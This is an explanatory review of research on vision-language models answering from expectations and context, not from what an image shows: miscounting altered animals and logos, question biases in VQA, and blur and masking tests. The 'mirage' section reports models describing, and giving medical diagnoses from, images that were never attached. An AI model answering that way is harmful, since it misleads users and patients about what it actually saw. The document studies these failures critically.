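Vision-language models (VLMs) can also often infer the kind of scene from a single object. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, covered everything but one object with grey and asked two VLMs which of eight kinds of scene it came from. LLaVA-1.5 was right 58.6% of the time and InternVL3.5 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing and about 97% for both models when given the whole picture. Many of the wrong answers were scenes in which the object sometimes appears, and counting those as correct raises both models to about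 85%.

Three properties of the object made a correct answer more likely: its size in the image, its frequency (the share of scenes of that kind that contain it), and its specificity (the share of pictures containing the object that show that kind of scene). Specificity had the most influence. A window has high frequency but low specificity for a bedroom, because most bedrooms have one but so do many other rooms. Earlier research had found that the same properties predict how well people infer a scene from an object. Vilas and colleagues compared their models with those published results and did not test people on the study's pictures.

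Even when they misidentified the object, LLaVA chose the right scene 41.8% of the time and InternVL 31.0%. Similarly, a person who sees something white and shiny may think of a bathroom before knowing whether the object is a sink or a bath.

The scene affected the two models differently when they had to identify the object. InternVL's accuracy rose from 76% with the object alone to 91% with the whole picture, while LLaVA's fell from 71% to 62%. Each question offered the correct object and seven others typical of different scenes, so a model that recognised a kitchen could often pick the right answer without looking at the object. This shortcut may account for some of InternVL's gain, but LLaVA's accuracy fell even though the same shortcut was available.

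One neighbouring object can mislead a VLM. In *ConfusedTourist* (2026), a flag beside a dish changes the model's answer about the dish. A flag is a reasonable clue to where food comes from, so relying on it is a mistake only if the dish is recognisable enough to outweigh that clue.

### Shared errors and different ones

People and models make similar mistakes mainly when the object is hard to see clearly. Both then rely more on the scene, and both do worse with a misleading scene than with no scene. Any observer that has learned which things occur together would be expected to make these mistakes, so they are weak evidence about whether people and networks process images in similar ways.

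People and models differ much more in their sensitivity to size. People notice when a keyboard is too large to be a phone, but the same sensitivity makes them overlook giant toothbrushes. The detectors of 2017 did neither. CRTNet, however, lost accuracy when objects were too big, so the older result doesn't apply to every network. None of these experiments tested current VLMs on wrongly sized objects.

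People also adjust during a task. In the toothbrush experiment, the students missed fewer giant objects in the last of five short blocks, although nobody had told them that sizes might be unusual. A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a detector shown the same series would treat the last giant toothbrush like the first. A VLM could in principle adjust to earlier pictures in a conversation, but the tests described here presented each question separately.

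People made most of their errors when they had only 200 milliseconds to view an image or one second to search it. The VLMs that missed the train in the office or added a ball to the baseball field had no such limit. Their mistakes resemble those of a hurried person, but it isn't clear that more time to look would help.

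## Do vision-language models report what they see or what they know?

Vision-language models do some of both. When a picture contradicts a familiar fact, such as the number of stripes in the Adidas logo, most tested models give the familiar answer far more often than people do. But many of their answers are still wrong when researchers hide what the object is or say in the prompt that it is unusual. The models seem both to default to the usual number and to be poor at counting the parts shown.

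### Familiar things with one detail changed

The five-legged puma from Vo and colleagues belongs to a set called VLMBias, which has 464 different pictures, each at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images in seven tasks. To make the animals, the researchers asked a language model for 100 well-known species and had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side. They told Gemini to add a leg, tried this four times per animal, and kept one clear picture each for 91 animals. GPT-4o drew altered logos, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and the researchers placed these on cars and on athletes' shoes. They chose these realistic settings partly to make the task harder, because some VLMs had counted the four stripes correctly in an early trial with the logo on plain white. They used code to draw the images for the other five tasks.

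The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini reasoned before answering, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not. The table gives the averages for these five models. The last column is the bias rate, the share of all answers that give the usual fact.

| Task | Images | Correct | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
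| Animals with an extra leg | 273 | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos with a changed part | 207 | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) boards with a piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 396 | 50.9% | 49.1% |
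| Grids with one odd cell | 168 | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average over the tasks | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The illusions raise the overall accuracy. Half of them are unaltered and the questions are yes/no, so guessing would get 50%. The five models answered correctly for 78.0% of the originals and 23.7% of the altered ones, which is roughly what we would expect if a model gave the well-known answer each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception and did better on the altered ones. Without the illusions, the average accuracy is 11.4% and the bias rate is 80.1%.

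The grids test a different kind of expectation. The number of dots or tally marks follows a regular pattern across all cells but one, and the question is about that cell. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have learned them. In 43.5% of cases, the models still gave the number that fits the pattern, so the surrounding cells rather than knowledge of the world misled them. In another 34%, they gave some other wrong number, so they probably also have trouble counting the marks.

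The models make these mistakes consistently. When o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every question five times, about 93% of their answers matched their most common answer to the same question. They reported 91% confidence on average.

The models also failed when they only had to answer yes or no. When asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they were always right about the original pictures but right about only 25.1% of the altered ones. Vo and colleagues then showed them the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" for only 11.8% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

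People can do this task if they have time to look. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people ten animals each, half of them altered, for a fixed time. For the altered animals, people counted correctly 50% of the time after 0.2 seconds, 70% after half a second, 83% after one second and 94% after two seconds. (The paper's summary gives a wider range, about 45% to 96%, which doesn't match these detailed results.) The groups were small, with 16 to 28 people each, but the trend is clear. About a third of people's answers gave the usual number at 0.2 seconds, compared with only 5% at two seconds. People who have little time to look make some of the same mistakes as the models, but they make fewer of them when they can look longer.

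### Hiding what the thing is

If recognising a puma leads a model to answer "four", the model should count more accurately when the rest of the animal is hidden. Vo and colleagues removed the surroundings of the counted parts and asked the same questions again. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

They attribute the improvement to removing the background, but their changes hid the subject as well as the scene behind it. They redrew the flags and boards so that the images no longer looked much like the originals, and in a related experiment on animals, they cropped the picture to the lower half of the body, where the legs are. Such changes can also make the counted parts larger or easier to find, as cropping did in the ObjectNet photographs, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone.

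The share of answers that were wrong in some way other than giving the usual number rose from about 7% before the change to about 27% after it. When the models stopped giving the usual number, they replaced it with a correct one only about half the time, so their earlier reliance on it had hidden a good deal of bad counting.

Vo and colleagues also tested whether the extra leg could be detected from a model's internal vectors. They used LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small VLM that joins a SigLIP vision encoder to a language model with half a billion parameters. They made 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only those vectors, to tell the two apart. The table gives the accuracy of the probe and of the whole VLM on new pictures, where guessing would give 50%.

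| Source of the answer | Mammals, 4 or 5 legs | Rectangles, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The VLM's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The VLM answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged mammals, although a simple classifier could distinguish these from four-legged mammals using the VLM's vectors all the way to the last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides this information with memorised knowledge.

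The first half of that conclusion has good support, although the probe may have detected traces of editing instead of the extra leg. In the main test, the images of five-legged animals went through an extra round of editing, and the same may have been true here. The rectangle results are harder to explain this way.

The second half is less certain because of the rectangle results. Nobody has a strong expectation about how many rectangles a picture contains, yet the VLM was right only 65.5% of the time. It often failed to use a number that its vectors contained, even when there was no background knowledge to override that number. The model is also very small, so the result may not carry over to the five large ones.

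### More reasoning, tools and hints

Asking the models to be careful improved their accuracy only slightly. Telling them not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised average accuracy on VLMBias by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7 points. Telling them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on the animals by 0.7 points.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini responded differently to stronger hints. Vo and colleagues showed both models a normal animal and a five-legged one, each with a verified label, and then told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

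| Model | Correct, no hint | Correct, with hints | Bias rate, no hint | Bias rate, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 60.8% | 79.7% | 30.4% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 8.3% | 97.3% | 13.0% |

GPT-4.1 could evidently count many of the legs once it stopped defaulting to four. The hints also stopped o4-mini from giving the usual number, but nearly four in five of its answers were then some other wrong number, so expectation was not the only obstacle. The hints may have pushed o4-mini into guessing, but it had the picture available throughout.

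Letting models reason for longer has mixed results. On VLMBias, the three models that reasoned scored 16% to 20%, compared with 14% and 17% for the two that didn't. The advantage was largest on the chess and xiangqi boards, where all three scored above 26% and the other two below 10%. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, which averaged 30.7%, and Grok 4, which averaged 17.7%. GPT-5 got 84.7% of the chess and xiangqi questions right but 4.8% of the animal questions. A model can check a chessboard in words, square by square, which may be harder to do with a picture of an animal.

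Within a single model, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to a peak of about 40% and then declined. Vo and colleagues call the decline overthinking. But the length of the reasoning was determined by the models, and it may be greatest on the questions that are hardest for them, so longer reasoning didn't necessarily cause the errors. The bias rate fell steadily as the reasoning got longer, meaning that the models gave the usual answer less often, though they didn't always give the right one instead.

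Tools had a similarly limited effect. When o4-mini could write code to crop and enlarge the image through the ChatGPT interface, its accuracy was 25.1%, compared with 23.2% on the same images without tools. It used tools on only about 30% of the questions and answered about 52% of those correctly. Its accuracy could be quite different if it used tools on every question, because o4-mini chose which questions to use them on. For the animals, it used tools on 40% of the questions and still answered only 8% of those correctly.

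Some much smaller models did far better on the animals. Moondream-2B, which has two billion parameters, points to each part it finds, and Vo and colleagues took the number of points as its answer. Moondream-2B got the leg count right for 74.4% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B, which can also point but often doesn't, got 90.1% right when it did. The extra legs are therefore clear enough for a model to find. Pointing didn't help with everything, since Moondream-2B got none of the grids right and 1.8% of the game boards.

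### A test limited mostly to small numbers

*CounterCount* was motivated partly by the objection that some images in VLMBias are hard to count for reasons unrelated to expectations. For example, a Go board has 19 lines in each direction, so a model that answers 19 for an altered board may just have been unable to count that many. *CounterCount* therefore keeps most of the numbers small and uses parts that stand out, such as the horns of a unicorn, the wheels of a car or the chimneys of a cottage. The researchers made 554 pairs of pictures, covering 379 subjects, with the image generator Nano Banana and marked by hand where the counted parts were.

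Fourteen open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered questions about ordinary and altered pictures with reasoning switched off. Each question had four options, including the true number and the usual one. The models scored 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers and one of the other two wrong options in 11.4%. The usual number accounted for 77% of the errors, compared with the roughly 33% expected if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. The results were nearly the same when the models had to write the number instead of choosing it.

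A high score on ordinary pictures did not predict a high score on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B got 64.6% and 62.1% of the altered ones right.

The models noticed added parts much more often than missing ones. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with a part removed and for 22% to 36% of those with a part added. An observer who follows Bayes' rule would show some difference, because a cat with three visible legs may have a fourth behind the others, while an extra tail is harder to explain as a trick of the view. But hidden parts can't explain most of the gap, because the researchers checked that each edit was clearly visible and people got nearly all the pictures right.

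Counting wasn't trivial for the models, even with small numbers. On the altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. It didn't fall this way on the ordinary pictures, since a model that has learned that spiders have eight legs doesn't need to count them. Accuracy also differed by subject, with the models getting 82% of the altered buildings right but only 20% of the altered insects and other crawling creatures, for which they gave the usual number 73% of the time. These creatures have thin legs, and often many of them, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from strong expectations and how much from weak visual evidence.

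### What shifts the answers

*CounterCount* tested four ways of moving the models away from the usual number. The table shows the average change on the altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Switch on reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
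| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The gain from blurring suggests that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. The gain is much smaller than the 21 points Vo and colleagues got by removing the surroundings, perhaps because the blur often fails to hide the subject.

The warning brought the models' average accuracy to 53.8%. People were at 97.5% without it and 97.8% with it, so they hardly needed it.

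Qwen3-VL-8B put 35% more attention weight on the counted parts when its answer was right than when it was wrong, and Gemma-3-4B put 20% more. This could mean that attention to the parts helps the model count, or just that clearer parts attract more attention and are also easier to count.

To separate the two, the researchers doubled or tripled the influence of the patches showing the counted parts in a small share of the model's attention heads, the units that calculate attention weights. In some versions, they also blocked those heads from using the rest of the image. These changes gave the model no new information about the picture, so a correct answer that appears only afterwards must rest on evidence the model had underused.

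The average gain of 3.3 points probably overestimates what the method would achieve elsewhere. The researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best one, and some settings will look good by chance. They present the result as an upper limit. The method also relies on the hand-drawn boxes, which a user would not have. More attention doesn't guarantee a right answer. Vo and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four".

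Naming the subject in the question appears to lower accuracy on some kinds of image, but not on animals. In *CounterCount*, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, and the researchers conclude that the picture, not the word, triggers the expectation. When Vo and colleagues added names to neutral questions, the average accuracy of o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 4.8 points. Nearly all of the loss came from the flags, boards and grids. The largest drop was on chess pieces, where o4-mini went from 44% to 16%. On the animals, the names made no difference, as in *CounterCount*. Perhaps a name matters only when the picture by itself calls up a weaker expectation.

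### Are the pictures or the settings to blame?

People scored 97.5% on the images in *CounterCount*, which shows that the right number is visible and that ambiguity is unlikely to explain the models' low scores there. A casual viewer might well do worse, though. Before taking part, participants had to pass a trial with ten pictures, six of them altered, so they were good at counting and knew what to expect. They could look at each picture for up to 25 seconds, and the score counts the majority answer of 25 people. Even so, none of these advantages could plausibly account for a gap of 48 points. The warning gave the models some of the same information and closed only a small part of the gap.

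*CounterCount* doesn't fully separate the effects of strong expectations from those of weak visual evidence, however. A model that fails to notice an edit will also give the usual number, so the 77% of errors that matched the usual number don't prove that models saw the edit and answered from knowledge anyway.

Both studies rely on generated pictures. Odd details left by the generator may contribute to the models' errors, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. In *CounterCount*, the same generator produced the ordinary pictures, and the models got most of them right. In VLMBias, the models also failed on flags and boards drawn with code, and GPT-4.1 did little better than the others on logos drawn by GPT-4o. The edited part itself could still look unnatural in a way that affects models but not people. Photographs of real animals with missing legs would help settle this, but it would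 be difficult to find photographs of ordinary animals that match them in every other respect.

More importantly, the main *CounterCount* results come from models with reasoning switched off. The 3.8-point gain from reasoning is the average of a single run on four open models, two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4. *CounterCount* does not report the gain for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, and commercial models may gain more from reasoning than small open ones. GPT-5's uneven results on VLMBias suggest that the gain will depend heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, scored 90.3% on the altered images of *CDH-Bench*, far above the *CounterCount* scores, although a lean towards "no" may have helped it on those yes/no questions. The 49.5% should therefore not be read as the limit of what VLMs can do.

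### Missing parts, odd colours and brain scans

Familiar objects can lead models to make mistakes other than miscounting. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) also tested models on objects without an expected part, altered logos and patterns on clothing and bags, and everyday objects with unusual features. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered images, some based on web pictures and some on generated ones.

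Its fifth domain uses MRI brain scans. A scanner can record the same slice of the brain in different ways, and a tumour looks different in each. Sun and colleagues copied the tumour region from one kind of scan into another and tested whether models detected the mismatch. The task tests consistency within an image and requires no diagnosis.

In PriVE-Bench's main tests, the prompt drew attention to the usual fact before asking the question, so the scores probably exaggerate how often a model would make these mistakes with a neutral question. The table gives averages over the five domains. "Usual answer" is the bias rate. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in points, when the model received the ordinary picture along with the altered one, and when it also received a close-up of the relevant region (a crop or an enlarged panel, whichever worked better for that model).

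| Model | Ordinary, correct | Altered, correct | Altered, usual answer | With both pictures | With a close-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +7.8 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +0.7 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | +9.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | +10.1 | −1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | +4.0 | −5.7 |
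| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | +4.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | +11.4 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | −8.0 | −5.2 |

Here, too, when the models were wrong, they mostly gave the usual answer. The bias rate was highest for counting, at 77.9%, followed by logos and patterns, at 68.4%. But the models also got 16% to 39% of the questions about ordinary pictures wrong, so some of their failures on the altered pictures must come from questions they couldn't answer anyway.

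The close-ups helped the two commercial models and did little or nothing for most of the others. Sun and colleagues chose the right region in advance, so a model that has to find it alone would probably gain less. For counting, even the better kind of close-up lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points, which agrees with o4-mini's poor results on the animals when it used tools. Enlarging a picture doesn't necessarily help a model that can't keep track of the legs in it.

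Seeing both pictures helped seven of the eight models, whereas the models in VLMBias did much worse than chance on a side-by-side test. The tests differ in many ways, including the models, questions and kinds of change, so it is unclear why the results differ.

### Are larger models more biased?

Vo and colleagues report that larger open models are more biased and suggest that more knowledge leads to more bias, but in *CounterCount* larger models generally did better. Both findings are correct for the models tested, though the first is weaker than it sounds. The table shows the four models it is based on, with their sizes in billions of parameters. The last column is 100% minus the other two percentages.

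| Model on VLMBias | Size | Correct | Usual answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12 | 12.2% | 59.0% | 28.9% |
| Pixtral-Large | 124 | 13.6% | 72.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 16.6% | 52.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 | 13.9% | 67.9% | 18.2% |

The larger models gave the usual answer more often, but mainly in place of other wrong answers. Their accuracy hardly changed, rising by 1.4 points in one family and falling by 2.7 in the other. A model has to recognise an Audi badge to give the usual number of rings, and a small model may not recognise it. A higher bias rate can therefore reflect better recognition with equally bad counting.

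The newer families mostly improve with size. In *CounterCount*, larger models had higher accuracy and lower bias rates in every open family except Gemma-3. In PriVE-Bench, the larger Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models were 9 to 10 points more accurate on altered images than the smaller ones, while the larger Gemma-3 model was 9 points less accurate. The two tests use different pictures and questions, so the Gemma-3 exception is probably not a quirk of either one.

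A model's training seems to matter at least as much as its size. Vo and colleagues tested three pointing models, which developers had trained to indicate where things are. These models averaged 36.0% on VLMBias, more than twice the average of the five large commercial models, and the 7-billion-parameter Molmo did slightly better than the 72-billion-parameter version. A model that has to mark each leg can't rely only on the expected number of legs.

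## How often do models answer visual questions without using the relevant part of the image?

Nobody has a reliable overall rate. When researchers blur or cover the part of a picture that a question is about, vision-language models give the same answer as before on anywhere from under half to nearly all of the questions. But a model may still be able to answer correctly from the rest of the picture or from general knowledge. An unchanged answer is therefore harder to interpret than an answer of "four" to a question about how many legs a five-legged dog has, where the model gives the usual number instead of the number shown.

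### Questions that give away their answers

The problem is older than today's VLMs. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task of answering free-form questions about images and released about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. People wrote the questions while looking at the images, so the wording often revealed the answer. Few people ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions starting with "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" scored 87%. Over the whole dataset, a model that received only the question scored 48.2%, and a similar model that also received the image scored 54.4%.

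*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined 263 questions that were each paired with at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, one model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. The repeated answer could still be correct. For example, people had asked "What covers the ground?" only about images where snow covered it, so "snow" was correct every time.

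Goyal and colleagues built a second version of the dataset, VQA v2, to make the image matter more. Suppose the question is "What sport is the man playing?" and the picture shows tennis. Online workers looked at the 24 images in the collection most similar to that picture and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, such as a man playing baseball. The new dataset contains the question twice, once with each image. A model that receives only the question has to give the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong.

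The workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions. For "What color is the banana?", for example, they would have needed a picture of a banana that wasn't yellow. The rebalancing therefore worked least well on questions where general knowledge is strongest. After training on VQA v2, the question-only model scored 43.0% and the similar model that was also given the images scored 51.6%. The images now added 8.6 points, up from 6.2.

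A model could still gain from learning which answers are common, because the same answers were about equally common in the training and test questions. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by redividing the questions so that the common answers differed between training and test. In one of the new VQA-CP datasets, the most common answer about sports is tennis in the training questions and skiing in the test questions. On the version made from VQA v2, the question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 16.0%, and the accuracy of the best model with images fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

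These drops exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, though they do show that the models depended heavily on the answers they had learned. If "black" was the answer to a "What color is the" question in the test, it was never the answer to one in training. A model that followed Bayes' rule would also do badly if it had learned that "black" almost never answers such questions.

### Answering with no image at all

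Recent models can also answer without an image, often without mentioning that it is missing. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and number plates. They sent the questions with no image attached to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described or relied on a nonexistent image in more than 60% of cases, which the researchers call a mirage. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in such tests, raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

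GPT-5 classified each answer as a mirage unless the answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The rate therefore measures how often models fail to notice or report a missing image. It doesn't show how often they ignore an image they do have. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat products than through the programming interfaces the researchers used. Mirages can still do harm, for instance when a patient's photograph fails to upload. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases more often than it reported normal findings or gave no diagnosis.

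Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The models may still have used the images when they had them, so this result doesn't support the conclusion in The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* that the images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30%.

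The percentages also include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options, GPT-5.1 scored 48% without images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. A model that knew 31% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would also score 48%, and one that knew 68% and guessed the rest would score 76%. Corrected for guessing in this way, GPT-5.1 kept about 45% of its accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers' counts on three of the benchmarks imply that it kept only 47% to 55% even before this correction.

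A model may answer from the text because the question contains enough information or because one option stands out. It may also have seen the question during training, since the benchmarks are public. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt included the benchmark's name, which suggests that it had learned something about those tests.

The chest X-ray result shows how much a model can learn from a benchmark's wording. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than all the leading VLMs in the comparison. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, though they hadn't practised on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is a poor test of the ability to read X-rays,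 but weak evidence about how the VLMs reached their answers, just as AlexNet's success after training on backgrounds was weak evidence about ordinary networks.

### Telling the model to guess

Researchers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses some of those questions. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told to guess than when it received the question with no mention of the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, its score with the instruction to guess was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and equal in two.

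Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if it had an image, but relies on more obvious clues when it is told to guess. They didn't test this directly. The instruction to guess also asked the model to write down its reason, which may have changed its answers in other ways. Whatever the cause, a test that tells the model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer from text alone.

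Their method for cleaning a benchmark, B-Clean, therefore doesn't tell models that the image is missing. It removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 75.3% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM (a medical benchmark), and 77.0% in MicroVQA (a benchmark about microscope images).

Those shares are easy to misread because B-Clean also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 58% of questions with four options, and on 49% with five options, as in the two scientific benchmarks. The remaining questions are also harder. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what remained of MicroVQA, less than the 20% expected from guessing. In many of the remaining questions, the text may point to a wrong option. Asadi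 and colleagues recommend using the cleaned sets only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

### Are there two kinds of mirage?

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that mirages have two causes. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model gets the answer from the question and uses no visual information. In the second, the spurious image, the question leads the model to form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there, and the model answers from that.

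One study compared the answers that two open vision-language models gave with and without the image. It labelled an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the questions with mirage-like answers as needing the image. The shares were 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA.

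To measure how much the question alone helps a model, they used an index:

index = ln(probability of the right answer given the question) − ln(probability of the right answer given only "What is the answer?")

For one of the models, Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD, the average was −0.41, so the question typically made it about a third less probable. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images, because the text doesn't help.

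That inference is weak, because an answer counts as mirage-like if it stays the same without the image, even if it is wrong. VQA-RAD contains many yes/no questions, and a model that leans towards "no" when unsure could give the same answer with and without the scan, without forming a false image. Linear probes on the models' internal vectors identified mirage-like answers best on VQA-RAD. This fits the two-cause account but doesn't establish it, and Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the account as a hypothesis. If the account is right, rewriting questions to remove their clues would prevent only the mirages that come from textual bias.

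### Blurring what the question is about

Tests without an image can't show which part of a picture a model uses when it has one. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, therefore blurred only the relevant region. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", a program picks out the word "spoon", a detector draws a box around the most likely spoon, and another program traces its outline. After blurring that area, Zhang measured how far the model's probabilities for its next word, or part of a word, had moved:

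sensitivity = sum over words of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is a word's probability with the clear picture and *q* is its probability with the blurred one. The sum is zero if blurring the picture doesn't change any of the probabilities. Zhang counts a model as insensitive to a question if the sum is below 0.05.

Suppose that the model can answer only "yes" or "no".

| Probability of "yes", clear | Probability of "yes", blurred | Sensitivity | Insensitive? | Same answer? |
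|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.037 | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 60% | 0.226 | No | Yes |
| 51% | 49% | 0.001 | Yes | No |

Low sensitivity usually goes with an unchanged answer, but the two aren't the same.

Zhang tested six open VLMs on three benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models were insensitive to between 40% and 97% of the questions. The share was usually lowest on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects, where it was 42% for the six models together. It was usually highest on HallusionBench, which includes many charts and diagrams, and MMVP was usually in between.

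The highest figures are the least informative. Zhang acknowledges that blurring one region is a poor test for charts, because a chart's meaning depends on its axes, labels and lines together. The detector also found no region for about 19% of the HallusionBench questions, so the program blurred the whole image.

The POPE figure has a different weakness. Many of POPE's questions are about objects that aren't in the picture, yet the detector failed to find a region for fewer than 3% of them, so it must often have marked something else. If there is no spoon and the program blurs a fork, a model that still answers "no" is answering correctly.

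Zhang's best control was to blur the whole image. On a sample of 200 questions, one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was insensitive to blurring the relevant region in 41.5% of cases, but to blurring the whole image in only 6%. The model was therefore using the image in most cases, though not necessarily the relevant region. Vision encoders also detect the local blur, but a model may detect that a spoon is blurred and still recognise it as a spoon.

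The six models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes this to similarities in how developers train vision encoders. We would also expect this if some pictures contain enough other evidence for any model to answer.

### Covering or replacing the object

To remove more of the evidence, Lan and colleagues blacked out three quarters of each picture. Seven open VLMs still scored 76% to 81% on POPE, compared with 94% to 98% on the full pictures. Without any picture, they scored 50% to 57%, close to guessing. The models clearly used the images, but they could often answer correctly without most of the picture. However, overall accuracy is an imprecise measure here, because covering a picture doesn't change the right answer about an object that was never in it.

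Lan and colleagues therefore also analyzed questions about objects that were present separately. The table shows how often the models answered "yes" to these POPE questions when the object was visible, when black covered its shape or a box around it, and when something unrelated had replaced it.

| Model | Visible | Shape covered | Box covered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
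| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The effect of covering the box depends on the benchmark. On MME, which has a wider range of questions, covering the box reduced the share of "yes" answers from 74–85% to 20–45%. A "yes" may still be sensible when only the outline or the scene remains.

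After a replacement, the right answer is "no", but the models still answered "yes" to 27% to 63% of the questions. A few of those answers may be correct, if the generator's edit failed or another object of the same kind remained in the picture. The wording of the questions can't explain the rest, because the models showed little preference for "yes" or "no" without an image. They favored "yes" more when they saw the edited picture, so something in the rest of the picture must have prompted it, most likely the scene, as when GPT-5 reported a ball on an empty baseball field.

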